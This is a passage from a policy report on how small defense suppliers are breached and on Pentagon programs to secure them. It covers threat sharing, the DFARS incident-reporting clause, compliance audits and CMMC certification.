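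### Thefts directly from large companies

South Korea's largest defense companies have repeatedly lost data. Yang writes that North Korea stole about 40,000 files from large South Korean defense firms between 2014 and 2016. The suspected losses at Daewoo Shipbuilding, now Hanwha Ocean, include designs for submarines and for warships with the Aegis combat system. In 2021 a lawmaker, Ha Tae-kyung, said the arms procurement agency had acknowledged a breach at Korea Aerospace Industries, the country's main aircraft maker (Yoo, *Ha Tae-kyung*). Ha feared that the hackers had taken blueprints of the KF-21 fighter, but the agency would not give details. Yang also cites a security company's finding that in 2019 North Korean hackers took design drawings from Uralvagonzavod, Russia's main tank manufacturer.

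In August and September 2023, according to Daum News, South Korea's intelligence service detected several North Korean attempts to hack prominent shipbuilders. Some went through the shipbuilders' IT subcontractors, while others used fraudulent emails sent to the shipbuilders' own employees. The hackers evidently had no fixed preference for going through subcontractors.

### Attacked more often, breached more easily, or slower to notice

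The claim that attackers try small firms more often has the weakest evidence. Testing it would require knowing how many attempts each firm faced, and large firms with good monitoring have the best records. A small firm with a basic firewall may face just as many attempts and record none. The public cases mostly suggest that attackers choose targets for their technology or their access to other networks. Small firms as a group may still receive a large share of the attempts because there are so many of them.

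It is much more likely that small firms are easier to break into, although the evidence is largely indirect. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that small defense firms probably lack adequate login security, patching and monitoring, but they infer this mainly from what such firms can afford. They talked to only four defense firms about their security, and the smallest had more than $80 million in revenue, so none resembled the Adelaide firm. They also cite a survey of small firms, not specifically defense suppliers, in which 62 percent used a single login step, usually a password. Their most direct evidence is a 2019 study by Sera-Brynn, a security assessment company, which found that the smallest defense contractors had the most trouble meeting the Pentagon's security requirements. No company in that study, including the largest, met every requirement.

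Large defense companies in South Korea are not necessarily secure either. The Korea Herald reported that the 18 largest had 124 cybersecurity employees among 18,043 defense staff, or about seven per company. That is far more than the single IT employee in Adelaide, but the company that Lazarus stole from had still left a test connection open between its two networks.

Attackers can seem to prefer small firms when those firms are simply easier to breach. Suppose that attackers try 100 large companies and 100 small ones once each, and steal from 2 of the large ones and 10 of the small ones. The public would hear of five times as many thefts from small firms, although the attackers had tried both groups equally. Any list of successful thefts has this problem because it leaves out the failed attempts.

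There are good reasons to think small firms take longer to notice an intrusion, but few measurements. Gonzales and colleagues say many small firms learn of an attack only when the FBI contacts them. RSA and Lockheed, by contrast, said they detected the intrusions themselves, though companies have an obvious interest in announcing that. The South Korean case weakens the contrast. Lazarus began its intrusion into the defense company in November 2022, 14 months before the joint inspections started. If The Korea Times is right that the victims did not know until the police investigated, a larger company missed the theft for much of that time. Expired logs make any comparison less reliable, because the start dates of the longest intrusions are the most likely to be lost.

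Thefts from small suppliers are undercounted for several reasons. A firm that does not notice a theft cannot report it, and one that does may keep quiet for fear of losing its customer. Gonzales and colleagues point out that the FBI may not know that a small victim is a defense contractor, in which case nobody would count the theft in the defense total.

Other biases make small suppliers look worse than they are. A prime that loses data would rather say the leak happened at a supplier, and officials may find it easier to criticize an obscure firm than the maker of the country's main fighter. When hackers steal from major companies, governments can also keep the details secret. South Korean authorities withheld the victims' names in 2024, and the procurement agency cited an ongoing investigation when it refused to discuss Korea Aerospace Industries in 2021. South Korean industry policy is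 already based on the assumption that hackers go through suppliers. Asia Economy's *Preventing Technology Theft... Defense Industry Infringement Response Association Promotes Technology Protection Project* gives this as the reason for a plan to help defense partner companies protect their technology.

No one can tell from public evidence which set of biases is larger. A government could find out by installing the same monitoring at a random sample of large and small suppliers, then counting the attempts, the break-ins and the days each firm took to notice a break-in.

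## Who could join the Pentagon's threat-sharing program

Small firms often learn of an intruder only when an outsider tells them, as the Adelaide firm did. The Pentagon's voluntary Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program could warn them earlier, because companies and the government use it to exchange information about attacks. Until 2024, however, a company could join only if it had government approval to handle classified information, which most machine shops lack. The Pentagon then dropped that condition, but two years later less than 2 percent of eligible firms were members.

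### What members receive and give

A member that finds an intruder tells the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center how the attack worked and what traces it left. The center's analysts combine such reports with government intelligence and public research, then send the results to the other members without naming the victim. Much of this material consists of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of known attackers, such as the internet address of a server that controls hacked machines or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Members can search their records for these indicators and block them.

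*Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 slide presentation by Kalka, the official who runs the exchange, lists 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 indicators for fiscal year 2025. Kalka also reports that companies cannot buy 95 percent of the center's threat data commercially. That is the program's own figure, and unique data may not be useful to a particular firm. Members can also have the center examine suspicious files for free and meet its analysts one to one. Those with the right clearance and equipment receive classified warnings with more detail about the attackers.

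Under the Department of Defense's March 2024 rule, members may share the threat information they receive only inside their own company and only with US citizens, and may use it only on systems in the United States, unless the Pentagon agrees to an exception. A prime contractor that receives a warning about attacks on bracket makers therefore cannot simply forward it to the shop that makes its brackets. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* lists a supply-chain amendment that some members can add to their agreements, which presumably allows some sharing with suppliers. Without that amendment, a supplier has to join the program to get the warnings.

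### The conditions for joining

The program began in 2008 with 16 companies, according to an undated press release from the DoD Cyber Crime Center. In May 2012 the Pentagon published a rule that opened it to any company that met certain conditions. The hardest to meet was having a facility clearance at the Secret level or above. The government grants clearances only to companies that need classified information to do a job or bid for one, so a firm cannot get a clearance just to receive warnings. The bracket shop could not have joined because it works entirely from unclassified drawings.

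In 2012, a company had to have a clearance and be able to store classified material, hold an account for government encryption equipment, and connect to the Pentagon's secure telephone and data systems. The Department of Defense (2015) relaxed the conditions in October 2015, in the same rule that made it mandatory to report certain cyber incidents. Since then, members have needed the storage and the secure equipment only if they want to receive classified warnings electronically.

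Members also needed a medium assurance certificate, a digital ID that a company buys from an approved vendor and uses to exchange encrypted email with the center. The Pentagon put the price at about $175 a year in 2024. The March 2024 rule let companies instead prove their identity through the online system that contractors use to get paid. Inside Government Contracts (2024), a law firm's blog, told contractors that they no longer had to buy a certificate to qualify.

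In practice, companies still needed the certificate. Kalka's 2024 presentation, *DC3 and the Defense Industrial Base*, warned that the change would "not be immediate". The certificate was still part of the application process in August 2024, according to the Department of Defense fact sheet *DoD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program*, and it was still a condition in 2026. This is probably because the center sends its warnings by encrypted email, which a payment account does not provide. The payment system also suits primes better than lower-tier suppliers. The bracket shop is paid by the hinge maker, so it may never have needed a Pentagon payment account.

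The certificate costs little, but getting one is another unfamiliar task for a small firm. One commenter on the 2024 rule suggested a campaign to explain the certificate's purpose to small businesses and help them get the hardware before they needed it.

Finally, each member signs a standard agreement on how it and the government will handle each other's information. The Pentagon designed this step with large companies in mind. In the Federal Register (2012), officials listed the contacts a member would provide, including the chief executive, chief information officer, chief information security officer, general counsel and chief privacy officer, or their equivalents. Companies typically named three to ten people. In a 50-person firm, the owner may hold several of these jobs, and the others may not exist. A member also had to review whether its practices were legal before it shared anything.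 The Pentagon clarified in 2013 that members did not have to hire outside lawyers for this review, and in 2024 it removed the reference to three to ten contacts so that small firms could name fewer.

The estimates of eligible firms in this table come from the March 2024 rule.

| Period | Main conditions | Eligible firms |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Secret clearance, storage for classified material, secure communications equipment, certificate, agreement | About 2,650 |
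| From 2015 | Secret clearance, certificate, agreement | About 8,500 in 2015 and 12,000 in 2022 |
| From April 2024 | An unclassified system that handles covered defense information, agreement and, in practice, certificate | Up to 80,000 |

Pentagon contracts use the term "covered defense information" for the CUI that a contractor must protect. Some of the 80,000 firms may not have any.

### Why the Pentagon kept the program small

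The Pentagon had good reason to be careful about whom it admitted. A warning loses much of its value once the attacker sees it, because the attacker can switch to a new server or alter the malicious file. Officials pointed out in 2012 that the attacker might already be inside a member's network and able to read the warning. Each new member adds to that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a given warning to the attacker it describes. With 100 members, the chance that the attacker sees the warning is about 10 percent. With 1,000 members it is about 63 percent, and with 8,000 members exposure is almost certain.

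Members also had to trust the program with details of their own break-ins, which companies treat as highly sensitive because a competitor could use them to win the next contract. Officials argued that members would report only if the government protected those details from release. That assurance is easier to give to a few hundred vetted companies than to tens of thousands of unknown ones. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports Kalka's view that anonymous sharing has built trust among members.

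Many companies outside the program evidently lacked that trust. In Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022), David McKeown, then the Pentagon's acting principal deputy chief information officer, described companies as reluctant to share anything. He said that if officials looked at a company's network and found it "abysmal", the company would not want that to leak.

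The center also had to be able to handle the reports. In 2012, the Pentagon planned to expand the program to 750 members over three years, more than a quarter of the eligible firms. Two commenters on that rule worried that less knowledgeable members would report too much, wasting analysts' time and obscuring the serious incidents (Federal Register, 2013).

The 2024 rule gives some idea of the work a larger program would create. Officials assumed that 8,000 members would submit 40,000 voluntary reports a year and that each would take about two hours of the center's time. That comes to 80,000 hours a year, the work of about 40 full-time analysts, and would cost roughly $4.1 million annually. The Pentagon was already spending $5.1 million a year to maintain the system that stores the reports. Cost was therefore a weak reason to keep firms out, although finding and training that many analysts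 could take years.

On the whole, these arguments are better reasons to limit what a small firm receives than to exclude it. The program issued both classified and unclassified warnings from the start, so the Pentagon could have sent only the unclassified ones to companies without clearances, as it has been willing to do since 2024. Commenters on the 2012 rule asked whether the conditions were too restrictive. Officials left the conditions unchanged in 2013, saying they were meant to protect the information the government sent out.

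Their answer is partly persuasive even for unclassified warnings, because a clearance means the government has vetted the company. But a clearance is poor evidence that the company's unclassified network is secure. Cleared contractors were the victims of the Russian campaign that American agencies described in 2022.

### Few eligible firms joined

The program had about 1,000 members when the Pentagon issued the new rule in March 2024. Membership had barely changed in a year, since DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to expand voluntary cyber information sharing with contractors* (2023) also put it at about 1,000. Those members made up about 8 percent of the 12,000 firms then eligible and 1.25 percent of the 80,000 that might have to report incidents.

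Nextgov's *The Pentagon wants to help boost cybersecurity for small contractors* reported a slightly higher figure the same month, with about 1,500 companies using the Cyber Crime Center's voluntary assistance services. That is 1.9 percent of the 80,000, or 0.75 percent of the estimated 200,000 companies in the supplier base. The two counts may differ because firms outside the program can use some of the center's services. Neither figure is far from McKeown's 2022 estimate that about 1 percent of contractors used the Pentagon's free help.

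The clearance condition turned away firms that wanted to join. The Pentagon received 80 applications in 2016 and 266 in 2022, and the share from ineligible firms rose from 10 percent to 45 percent. Ineligible applicants therefore increased from about 8 to about 120 a year, accounting for about 60 percent of the growth in applications. Interest among ineligible firms was probably higher, because a firm that read the conditions first had no reason to apply. Even so, 120 applicants is very few compared with the 68,000 firms the Pentagon later made eligible.

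The conditions explain only part of the low membership, since about 11,000 of the 12,000 firms that met the clearance requirement had not joined either. If the Pentagon had admitted firms without clearances from the beginning, and they had joined at the same rate of about 8 percent, the program would have had about 6,700 members instead of 1,000. More than 73,000 firms would still have been outside it.

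Pentagon officials expected only a tenth of the eligible firms, or 8,000, ever to apply to the program. They expected it to take about nine years to reach that number, adding some 800 members a year. Stacy Bostjanick, the Pentagon's chief of defense industrial base cybersecurity, told reporters in March 2024 that officials were looking forward to "having a problem with too many people in the program".

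They have not had that problem yet. In *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners*, Collins (2026) reported more than 1,200 members in April 2026, and Host reported 1,300 in May. The program had gained about 300 members in two years, while the Pentagon had forecast a gain of 1,600, for a total of 2,580. If it keeps adding 150 a year, it will take about 45 more years to reach 8,000. Growth may turn out to be faster, because the center had stopped admitting new members, for what Host calls a brief period, before it reopened the program in spring 2026.

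### How many members are small

There appears to be no public breakdown of the membership by company size. The closest is the Cyber Crime Center's press release on its 1,000th member, which describes large cleared contractors as prominent among the early members and small and medium-sized companies as the focus of recent growth, but gives no numbers for either group.

Most cleared contractors appear to have revenue of $100 million or less. Gonzales and colleagues estimated that only about 266 defense firms had more than that, so even if all of them were cleared, more than 11,700 of the 12,000 cleared contractors would be smaller. If all 266 had joined the program, more than 700 of its 1,000 members in 2024 would still have been smaller firms. The estimate is rough, but even if there were twice as many larger firms and all of them had joined, almost half of the members would still be smaller.

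These figures show that the program was not limited to giants like Lockheed Martin, but not whether it reached firms like the one in Adelaide. Both a company with $90 million in revenue and a 15-person plating shop count as small here, but only the first can afford a security team. The number of members that are lower-tier subcontractors is also not public.

Inside Government Contracts notes that smaller contractors were less likely to meet the old conditions, which is plausible, but the conditions did not depend directly on size. A ten-person consultancy that advised on a classified radar could join if it had a clearance, while a 300-person foundry that cast unclassified parts could not, even though it would hold many more of the drawings the program was meant to protect. The exclusion therefore fell most heavily on manufacturers with only unclassified work, many of which are in the lower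 tiers.

### What a firm with one IT employee can do with a warning

Suppose the bracket shop joins today. It handles CUI and is a subcontractor on a Pentagon contract, which is enough to qualify under the conditions the DoD Cyber Crime Center published when it reopened the program. The shop buys its certificate and signs the agreement. The warnings then go to its only IT employee, who also looks after the office computers, the email and the software for the cutting machines.

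At the 2025 rate, the center issues about 500 indicators and five reports per working day. If the employee spent one minute on each indicator, a year's indicators would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a full-time job. Software can do most of this work, but only if the shop has the right equipment and someone has set it up. To use a list of internet addresses, the shop needs a firewall that can block them, record past connections, and keep those records long enough to search. To look for a malicious file, it needs software on every computer to recognize the file's fingerprint.

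Someone then has to decide what a match means. A listed address may belong to a cloud company that also hosts legitimate websites, so blocking it could cut the shop off from a customer. A connection to that address three weeks ago may be the first sign of a theft or just an employee reading the news. A security analyst would know which other records to check, but an employee who has never investigated an intrusion may have to choose between ignoring the match and shutting down the network.

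This is harder because the center was still sending its warnings by encrypted email in 2026, and Kalka listed automated sharing as "in development". Officials had reported in the March 2024 rule that members could feed threat data directly into their own software through DIBNet, the program's web portal. But the Pentagon closed the portal in June 2025 to cut costs, according to Hive Systems' *The Death of DIBNet* (2025), a security company's blog post. A large contractor can assign people to move the contents of an email into its security tools, but the email may well sit unread at the bracket shop.

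Even a firm that used every indicator would still be vulnerable to many attacks. In the Adelaide breach, a list of known attackers' addresses would have exposed the intruder only if an earlier victim had reported the same server or tool. The firm would probably have gained more from a short message telling it which passwords to change and which program to update. In the 2024 rule, the Pentagon acknowledged that a broader membership would need more tailored information and said it was working on this.

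Money is a smaller obstacle than skill. The Pentagon estimates that five voluntary reports and four optional day-long meetings a year would cost a member about $4,600 in staff time. But it bases that estimate on the wage of an information security analyst, and the bracket shop does not employ one. If the shop's IT employee is a permanent resident rather than a citizen, the shop also needs the Pentagon's permission before that person can read the warnings. A commenter on the 2012 rule suggested adding language on green cards, but the Pentagon kept the restriction to citizens.

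Many small firms pay an outside company to run their IT, and the program's rules allow a member to share warnings with such a provider. The member must name the provider to the Pentagon, which decides whether to trust it with the information, and the provider must sign a binding agreement. This could solve much of the staffing problem, because one competent provider could load the indicators for dozens of member firms. The provider could not freely use the indicators for its other customers, though. Its access to dozens of defense suppliers would also make it an obvious target, like the maintenance company that North Korean hackers used to reach a South Korean subcontractor.

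The center can also do part of the work for members through a free service that reads their firewall records, compares them with its indicators and, if they wish, automatically blocks the most dangerous connections. That would suit the bracket shop much better than a daily email. Kalka counts a little over 350 firewalls on the service, so even if each belonged to a different member, only about a quarter of the 1,300 members would be using it.

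## The contract clause that passes security duties down the chain

Joining the threat-sharing program is voluntary, but clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules, contractually requires firms that hold covered defense information to protect it. The May 2024 text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (DFARS, 2024), requires a company to secure the systems that hold the data, report cyber incidents, and put the same terms in any subcontract that involves the data. The Pentagon has had to include the clause in its contracts since October 2016, except those only for off-the-shelf goods (Federal Register, 2016).

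The clause requires companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, the federal list of security requirements for company systems that hold CUI. They must, for example, use a second login step, limit employees' access to what their jobs require, keep and review records of network activity, and fix known software flaws promptly. The clause applies whichever edition is in force when the Pentagon asks for bids, so a shop with several orders could have had to follow two editions at once. A later Pentagon order, posted by ND-ISAC as *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, avoids this by holding contractors to Revision 2, which has 110 requirements.

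The deadline for meeting the requirements was the end of 2017. But a company could win a contract without meeting them all, because the Pentagon also accepted a plan to meet them later.

A company that discovers an incident has 72 hours to report it to the Pentagon. To file the report, it needs the same digital certificate that members of the threat-sharing program buy, so a company without one has to get it within those 72 hours. The company must also work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, send any malicious software it finds to the Cyber Crime Center, and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days.

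The 72 hours begin only when the company discovers the incident. If the clause had covered the Adelaide firm, the 72 hours would not have begun until government investigators arrived in November 2016.

### From the prime to the machine shop

In the bracket example, the Pentagon's contract with the prime contains the clause. The prime must copy it into its order to the door maker, the door maker into its order to the hinge maker, and the hinge maker into its order to the machine shop. Each company must use the text "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Each must also decide whether the information its supplier needs is still covered defense information, and can ask the Pentagon's contracting officer if it is unsure. The hinge maker therefore makes a legal judgment about Pentagon data even though it has no contract with the Pentagon.

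A lower-tier subcontractor that finds an intruder in its network reports directly to the Pentagon and receives a report number. It gives the number to the company that hired it, and under related DFARS instructions each company passes the number up until it reaches the prime contractor. The clause does not require the subcontractor to tell its customers what the intruder took. Unless the companies' own contracts require more, the prime may learn that an incident happened somewhere below it but not which drawings to treat as stolen.

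A shop that cannot meet a requirement, or has an equally good alternative, can ask for an exception. The request goes to the contracting officer and then to the Pentagon's chief information officer. The process is reasonable for a prime, which deals with the contracting officer regularly, but the shop may not know which program it is working on.

### Where the clause fails

Companies can't carry out these security duties if they don't know that they hold protected data. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that Pentagon offices had no process for marking documents that contained CUI or for telling contractors which kind of CUI a contract involved. The offices did not always know which contracts required a company to hold CUI.

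The duty applies even to unmarked information, because the definition of covered defense information, as written, includes protected information that a contractor receives or creates while doing the work. If the hinge maker redraws the bracket on its own form and leaves off the marking, the shop still has the duty but is much less likely to know about it.

Buyers can also make the opposite mistake and put the clause in every order. A purchasing clerk could get into trouble for leaving it out of an order that needs it, but probably not for adding it to one that doesn't. The firm that mows the grass then signs the same clause as the bracket shop, and neither can tell from its contract whether it has anything to protect.

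Before the Pentagon introduced certification, companies assessed their own compliance with the contract clause, and auditors found that contracting offices had no process for verifying the results. In May 2018 the Pentagon gave the agency now called the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency the job of overseeing how contractors protected controlled unclassified information (CUI), but by February 2019 it had not begun to oversee any of them.

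A small firm therefore had good reason to sign a clause it could not meet. It would probably lose the order if it refused, and nobody was likely to visit to check its security if it accepted. For example, the contract of one apparently small business in the audit, which the inspector general calls Contractor D, included the clause, but its employees logged in with only a username and password. The system administrator told the auditors that a second login step was a financial hardship for small businesses, though the company planned to add one by June 2019. Every user had the same access to the system that held CUI because some employees did several jobs. The company had also installed a tool that could produce reports on system activity, but did not use it for that.

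A company can evidently meet some of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 without making its data much harder to steal. The standard requires computers to lock when left unused but does not say how soon. Contractor D set its computers to lock after 60 minutes because employees had complained about entering their passwords too often. The inspector general wanted the Pentagon to require a lock after 15 minutes and passwords of at least 15 characters. The chief information officer's office replied that federal rules on CUI did not allow it to impose stricter requirements, and the inspector general disagreed.

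### How many companies complied

Gonzales and colleagues, citing the Sera-Brynn study, state that no defense firm had fully implemented NIST SP 800-171 by July 2019, a year and a half after the deadline. The study covers one security company's assessments, which cannot establish this for tens of thousands of firms. Full compliance is also a strict test, because a company fails it whether it misses one requirement or 60. The study is better evidence that partial compliance was normal.

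The inspector general's audit has more detail but a small sample. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they had no CUI, or they kept it only on government systems. The auditors added one company from an earlier audit, for a total of ten, but tested security controls at only nine because the other used government equipment.

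Eight of the nine companies had weak rules for locking idle computers or blocking repeated login attempts. Seven did not enforce strong passwords, six were slow to fix known flaws, and six did not protect CUI on removable media such as thumb drives. According to the summary, seven did not enforce a second login step, but the detailed findings list all nine as not using it everywhere. Another company, Contractor H, let users keep guessing passwords indefinitely, with three more attempts every 25 minutes, to reduce calls to its help desk.

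The auditors did not choose the companies at random, so these counts are not failure rates for the whole industry. All the companies had direct contracts with the Pentagon (the nine from the original sample held 3,374 contracts in total), so the audit provides no direct evidence about lower-tier subcontractors. But a machine shop with one IT employee is unlikely to have done better than companies that dealt with the Pentagon regularly.

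Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits of 29 contractors between 2018 and 2023. Four of the five found weak logins, unprotected removable media, and flaws that companies had not identified or fixed in time. The auditors made 116 recommendations, of which 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

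Few companies reported incidents either. From March 2015 through June 2018, 126 contractors reported a total of 248 incidents to the Cyber Crime Center. Those contractors were about 0.16 percent of the 80,000 companies that the Pentagon later estimated might have to report. Some of the others surely had nothing to report, but it is hard to believe that all of them went more than three years without an incident. Most of the missing reports probably should have come from companies that did not notice an intruder or did not know they had to report one.

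### What security would cost a small firm

Gonzales and colleagues also estimated whether small firms could afford to comply. They assumed that a defense firm spends 4.7 percent of its revenue on IT and 5.9 percent of its IT budget on security. They compared that security spending with recommended levels of 14 and 22 percent of the IT budget, and with the cost of the security staff they thought a firm of each size needed. The table applies their figures to four sizes of firm. Their staffing advice starts at $10 million, so the $3 million firm is an addition to their analysis.

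| Annual revenue | IT budget | Estimated security spending | Recommended security spending | Cost of recommended security staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $141,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 to $31,000 | No estimate |
| $10 million | $470,000 | $28,000 | $66,000 to $103,000 | $131,000 (one person) |
| $50 million | $2.35 million | $139,000 | $329,000 to $517,000 | $263,000 (two people) |
| $100 million | $4.7 million | $277,000 | $658,000 to $1.03 million | $788,000 (six people) |

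For a company with $10 million in revenue, one security specialist would cost more than even the higher recommended budget, leaving nothing for software. The study also underestimates staff costs. It adds 33.6 percent to the median salary for benefits, but 33.6 percent is the share of total compensation that goes to benefits, so the cost per person should be about $148,000 instead of $131,000.

The size of the spending gap is much less certain. The 5.9 percent is the middle of three consulting firms' estimates for ordinary businesses, which range from 3.7 to 10 percent. The 22 percent is the average of a 14 percent recommendation from IBM and the 30 percent that hacked companies may spend, assuming that as many as half of all defense firms have been attacked. The only two defense firms that gave the researchers a figure spent 35 and 37 percent, far more than the model predicts. Both had revenue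 above $200 million, so their figures are weak evidence about machine shops.

The conclusion about very small firms doesn't depend on these percentages. A shop with $3 million in revenue would have to spend its entire IT budget to employ one specialist, so the study proposes that the Pentagon provide security tools itself.

### The intrusions that Transportation Command missed

The most detailed evidence on reporting predates the current clause. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment largely on private companies' planes and ships, began adding its own reporting clause to contracts in 2010. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, published in 2014, found about 50 intrusions and other cyber events at the command's contractors in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful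 intrusions by the kind of group that usually works for a government. The committee reported that all 20 were linked to China and that the command knew of two of them.

The total of 20 comes from two searches. The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013, and three reported 32 between them, including one from that August. Eleven of the 32 were linked to China, and the command knew of one of those 11. According to the committee's press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, the FBI or Pentagon agencies knew of at least nine others. The command knew of one of those too.

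More than 80 companies were subject to the command's clause, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports from them. Both companies that reported thought they did not have to. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee understood it as the command did. The command wanted companies to report any intrusion into a system that held Pentagon data, while one airline thought the clause covered only intrusions that affected the data itself.

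The contractor with the most intrusions, 24, had the clause in its contract only as an option, which the command had never exercised. Another contractor had subcontracted most of its work and thought the clause covered only one network, which the subcontractor ran. When the committee asked, the company found contract documents on several subcontractor networks and on its own. A prime contractor needs to know where its data is to tell which break-ins to report.

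Government agencies also failed to tell the command what they knew. The FBI often did not know that a victim worked for the command, because the command did not give it a list of contractors until January 2014, when the inquiry was almost over. The Cyber Crime Center knew of ten successful intrusions at six of the contractors, but the command knew of only one. The threat-sharing program's promise of anonymity kept this information from the command, although the rules allowed an exception for national security.

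The current DFARS clause fixes part of this by covering incidents that threaten a contractor's ability to provide support the Pentagon has designated as critical, even if no Pentagon data is involved, and by requiring all reports to go to one place. It cannot help when companies do not notice intruders. Eight of the 11 contractors told the committee they knew of no intrusions, and the committee pointed out that this did not mean there had been none.

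### Who answers for a subcontractor

At a May 2021 hearing (published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cybersecurity of the Defense Industrial Base*, 2025), Senator Joe Manchin asked how the Pentagon would hold primes responsible for their subcontractors' security. He said he had been raising the issue for a couple of years. Jesse Salazar, the Pentagon's industrial policy official, said one aim of certification was to "hold primes accountable" and to have outside assessors check contractors and subcontractors.

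There is a good case for Manchin's position. The prime chooses its direct suppliers and decides what data to send them. It also has a security department, which most of those suppliers lack. If a theft from a supplier costs the prime nothing, the prime has little reason to pay more for a supplier with better security.

The case against having primes inspect lower-tier suppliers is that they may have neither the right nor the means. The clause lets the Pentagon demand access to a company's equipment after an incident but gives the prime no such right. The prime has no contract with the hinge maker or the machine shop and may not know who they are. A supplier that also works for a rival prime would have good reason to keep both primes off its network. Salazar said the average American aerospace company has more than 12,000 companies in its supply chain. If each inspection took one inspector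 a week, about 250 inspectors would need a full year to inspect them all once.

Primes can write inspections into their own orders, so the argument that they lack the right to inspect is weak for direct suppliers. It is much stronger further down the chain. Each company could inspect the one below it, but a small parts maker may have nobody able to judge its supplier's network. Primes also have a reason not to look too closely. If they find a failing supplier, they have to withhold controlled unclassified information (CUI) from it, which may delay production they could have continued by only collecting signatures. Making primes responsible would change this only if a supplier's signature no longer excused them.

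The False Claims Act already penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. A company can owe three times the government's losses, plus up to $27,018 for each false claim as of 2023, and private citizens can sue on the government's behalf. The law also covers anyone who causes a false claim, so it could presumably reach a subcontractor whose false assurance led the prime to bill for work that broke the rules. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the law against contractors that lie about their security. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that by October 2023 its staff had helped with five of these investigations and found unfixed flaws in all five. The investigations were still under way and the companies' names were not public. Such cases often depend on an insider, but the only person in the bracket shop who knows enough to complain is the IT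 employee whose own work is at issue.

At the same hearing, Senator Mike Rounds warned that stricter requirements without financial or other help would probably drive innovative small firms away from defense work. He also suggested that small suppliers should hold less data, since he saw no reason for companies at the bottom of the chain to have large amounts of sensitive information about a whole program. The bracket shop does not need the drawing of the door assembly, and the Adelaide firm probably had little use for a diagram showing where a ship's captain sits. A prime contractor can limit what it sends without inspecting its suppliers, and the Pentagon could check that it had done so from the contractor's own records.

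## Certification of suppliers and its suspension in 2026

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the security requirements in their contracts. Its auditors kept finding companies that did not, so it created CMMC to check. According to GAO, Congress had ordered a consistent framework for contractors' security in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon simplified the first version of CMMC in November 2021, after companies objected to the complexity and the cost of outside audits, and completed the program's rule in October 2024. Certification terms began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. Audits by outside firms were due to start spreading through defense contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended them on July 13, 2026.

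For most companies, CMMC adds no new security measures. The bracket shop already has to meet all 110 requirements because it signed the contract clause. CMMC changes who checks the shop's compliance and how long the shop can put off requirements it has not met. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, explain that the older rules let companies rely broadly on plans to fix gaps later. CMMC accepts such plans only for some requirements, and a company must complete the plans within 180 days.

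### The three levels

A company's level depends on the information it handles. This table gives the full plan, including the audits that the Pentagon later suspended.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company, every three years |
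| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI, such as military technical drawings | 110 | An accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programs or high-value assets | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

A Pentagon program office chooses the level for the prime's contract, and each subcontractor's level depends on the data it receives. A firm that gets only contract information needs Level 1. A firm that handles CUI needs at least Level 2, with an outside audit if the prime's contract requires one. It does not automatically need Level 3 when the prime does.

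In the fighter example, the bracket shop would need an outside audit because it works from a military drawing. The firm that mows the grass would need Level 1, and a company that sells only catalog bolts would need no certificate. The plating firm would need the audit if the hinge maker sends it the full bracket drawing, but Level 1 may be enough if the hinge maker can describe the job without controlled information. A company that sends less data down the chain therefore has more suppliers to choose from.

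*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that primes increasingly demand Level 2 from small subcontractors whose current work involves no CUI, in case they need to share some later. CSIS compares this to insurance. It costs the prime little because the supplier pays for the audit.

Outside assessors read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures. The Cyber AB, a private body that works for the Pentagon under a no-cost contract, authorizes the assessment firms. Each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment by Pentagon staff.

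The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I began on November 10, 2025, and called for self-assessments. Phase II, due on November 10, 2026, would have made outside audits a condition of winning many contracts that involve CUI. Phase III would have added Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and Phase IV would have extended CMMC to all covered contracts in November 2028. Ramish and Prince point out that, for the first three years, program offices could decide whether a contract needed a CMMC level. Some offices used this discretion to ask for outside audits before Phase II.

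### What an audit would cost a small supplier

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first Level 2 audit and affirmation would cost about $102,000, according to CSIS. About $31,000 would go to the assessment firm, and the other $71,000 would cover the company's own work to prepare, write documents and take part in the audit. GAO gives the Pentagon's range for all types of assessment as $4,042 to $117,768.

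These estimates leave out the cost of the security measures themselves, because officials assumed that companies already had them. A company without them may have to buy login tools and encryption, build a separate network for CUI, and pay people to run it all. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates the total can reach about $594,000.

The burden depends heavily on the size of the firm, as these three examples show.

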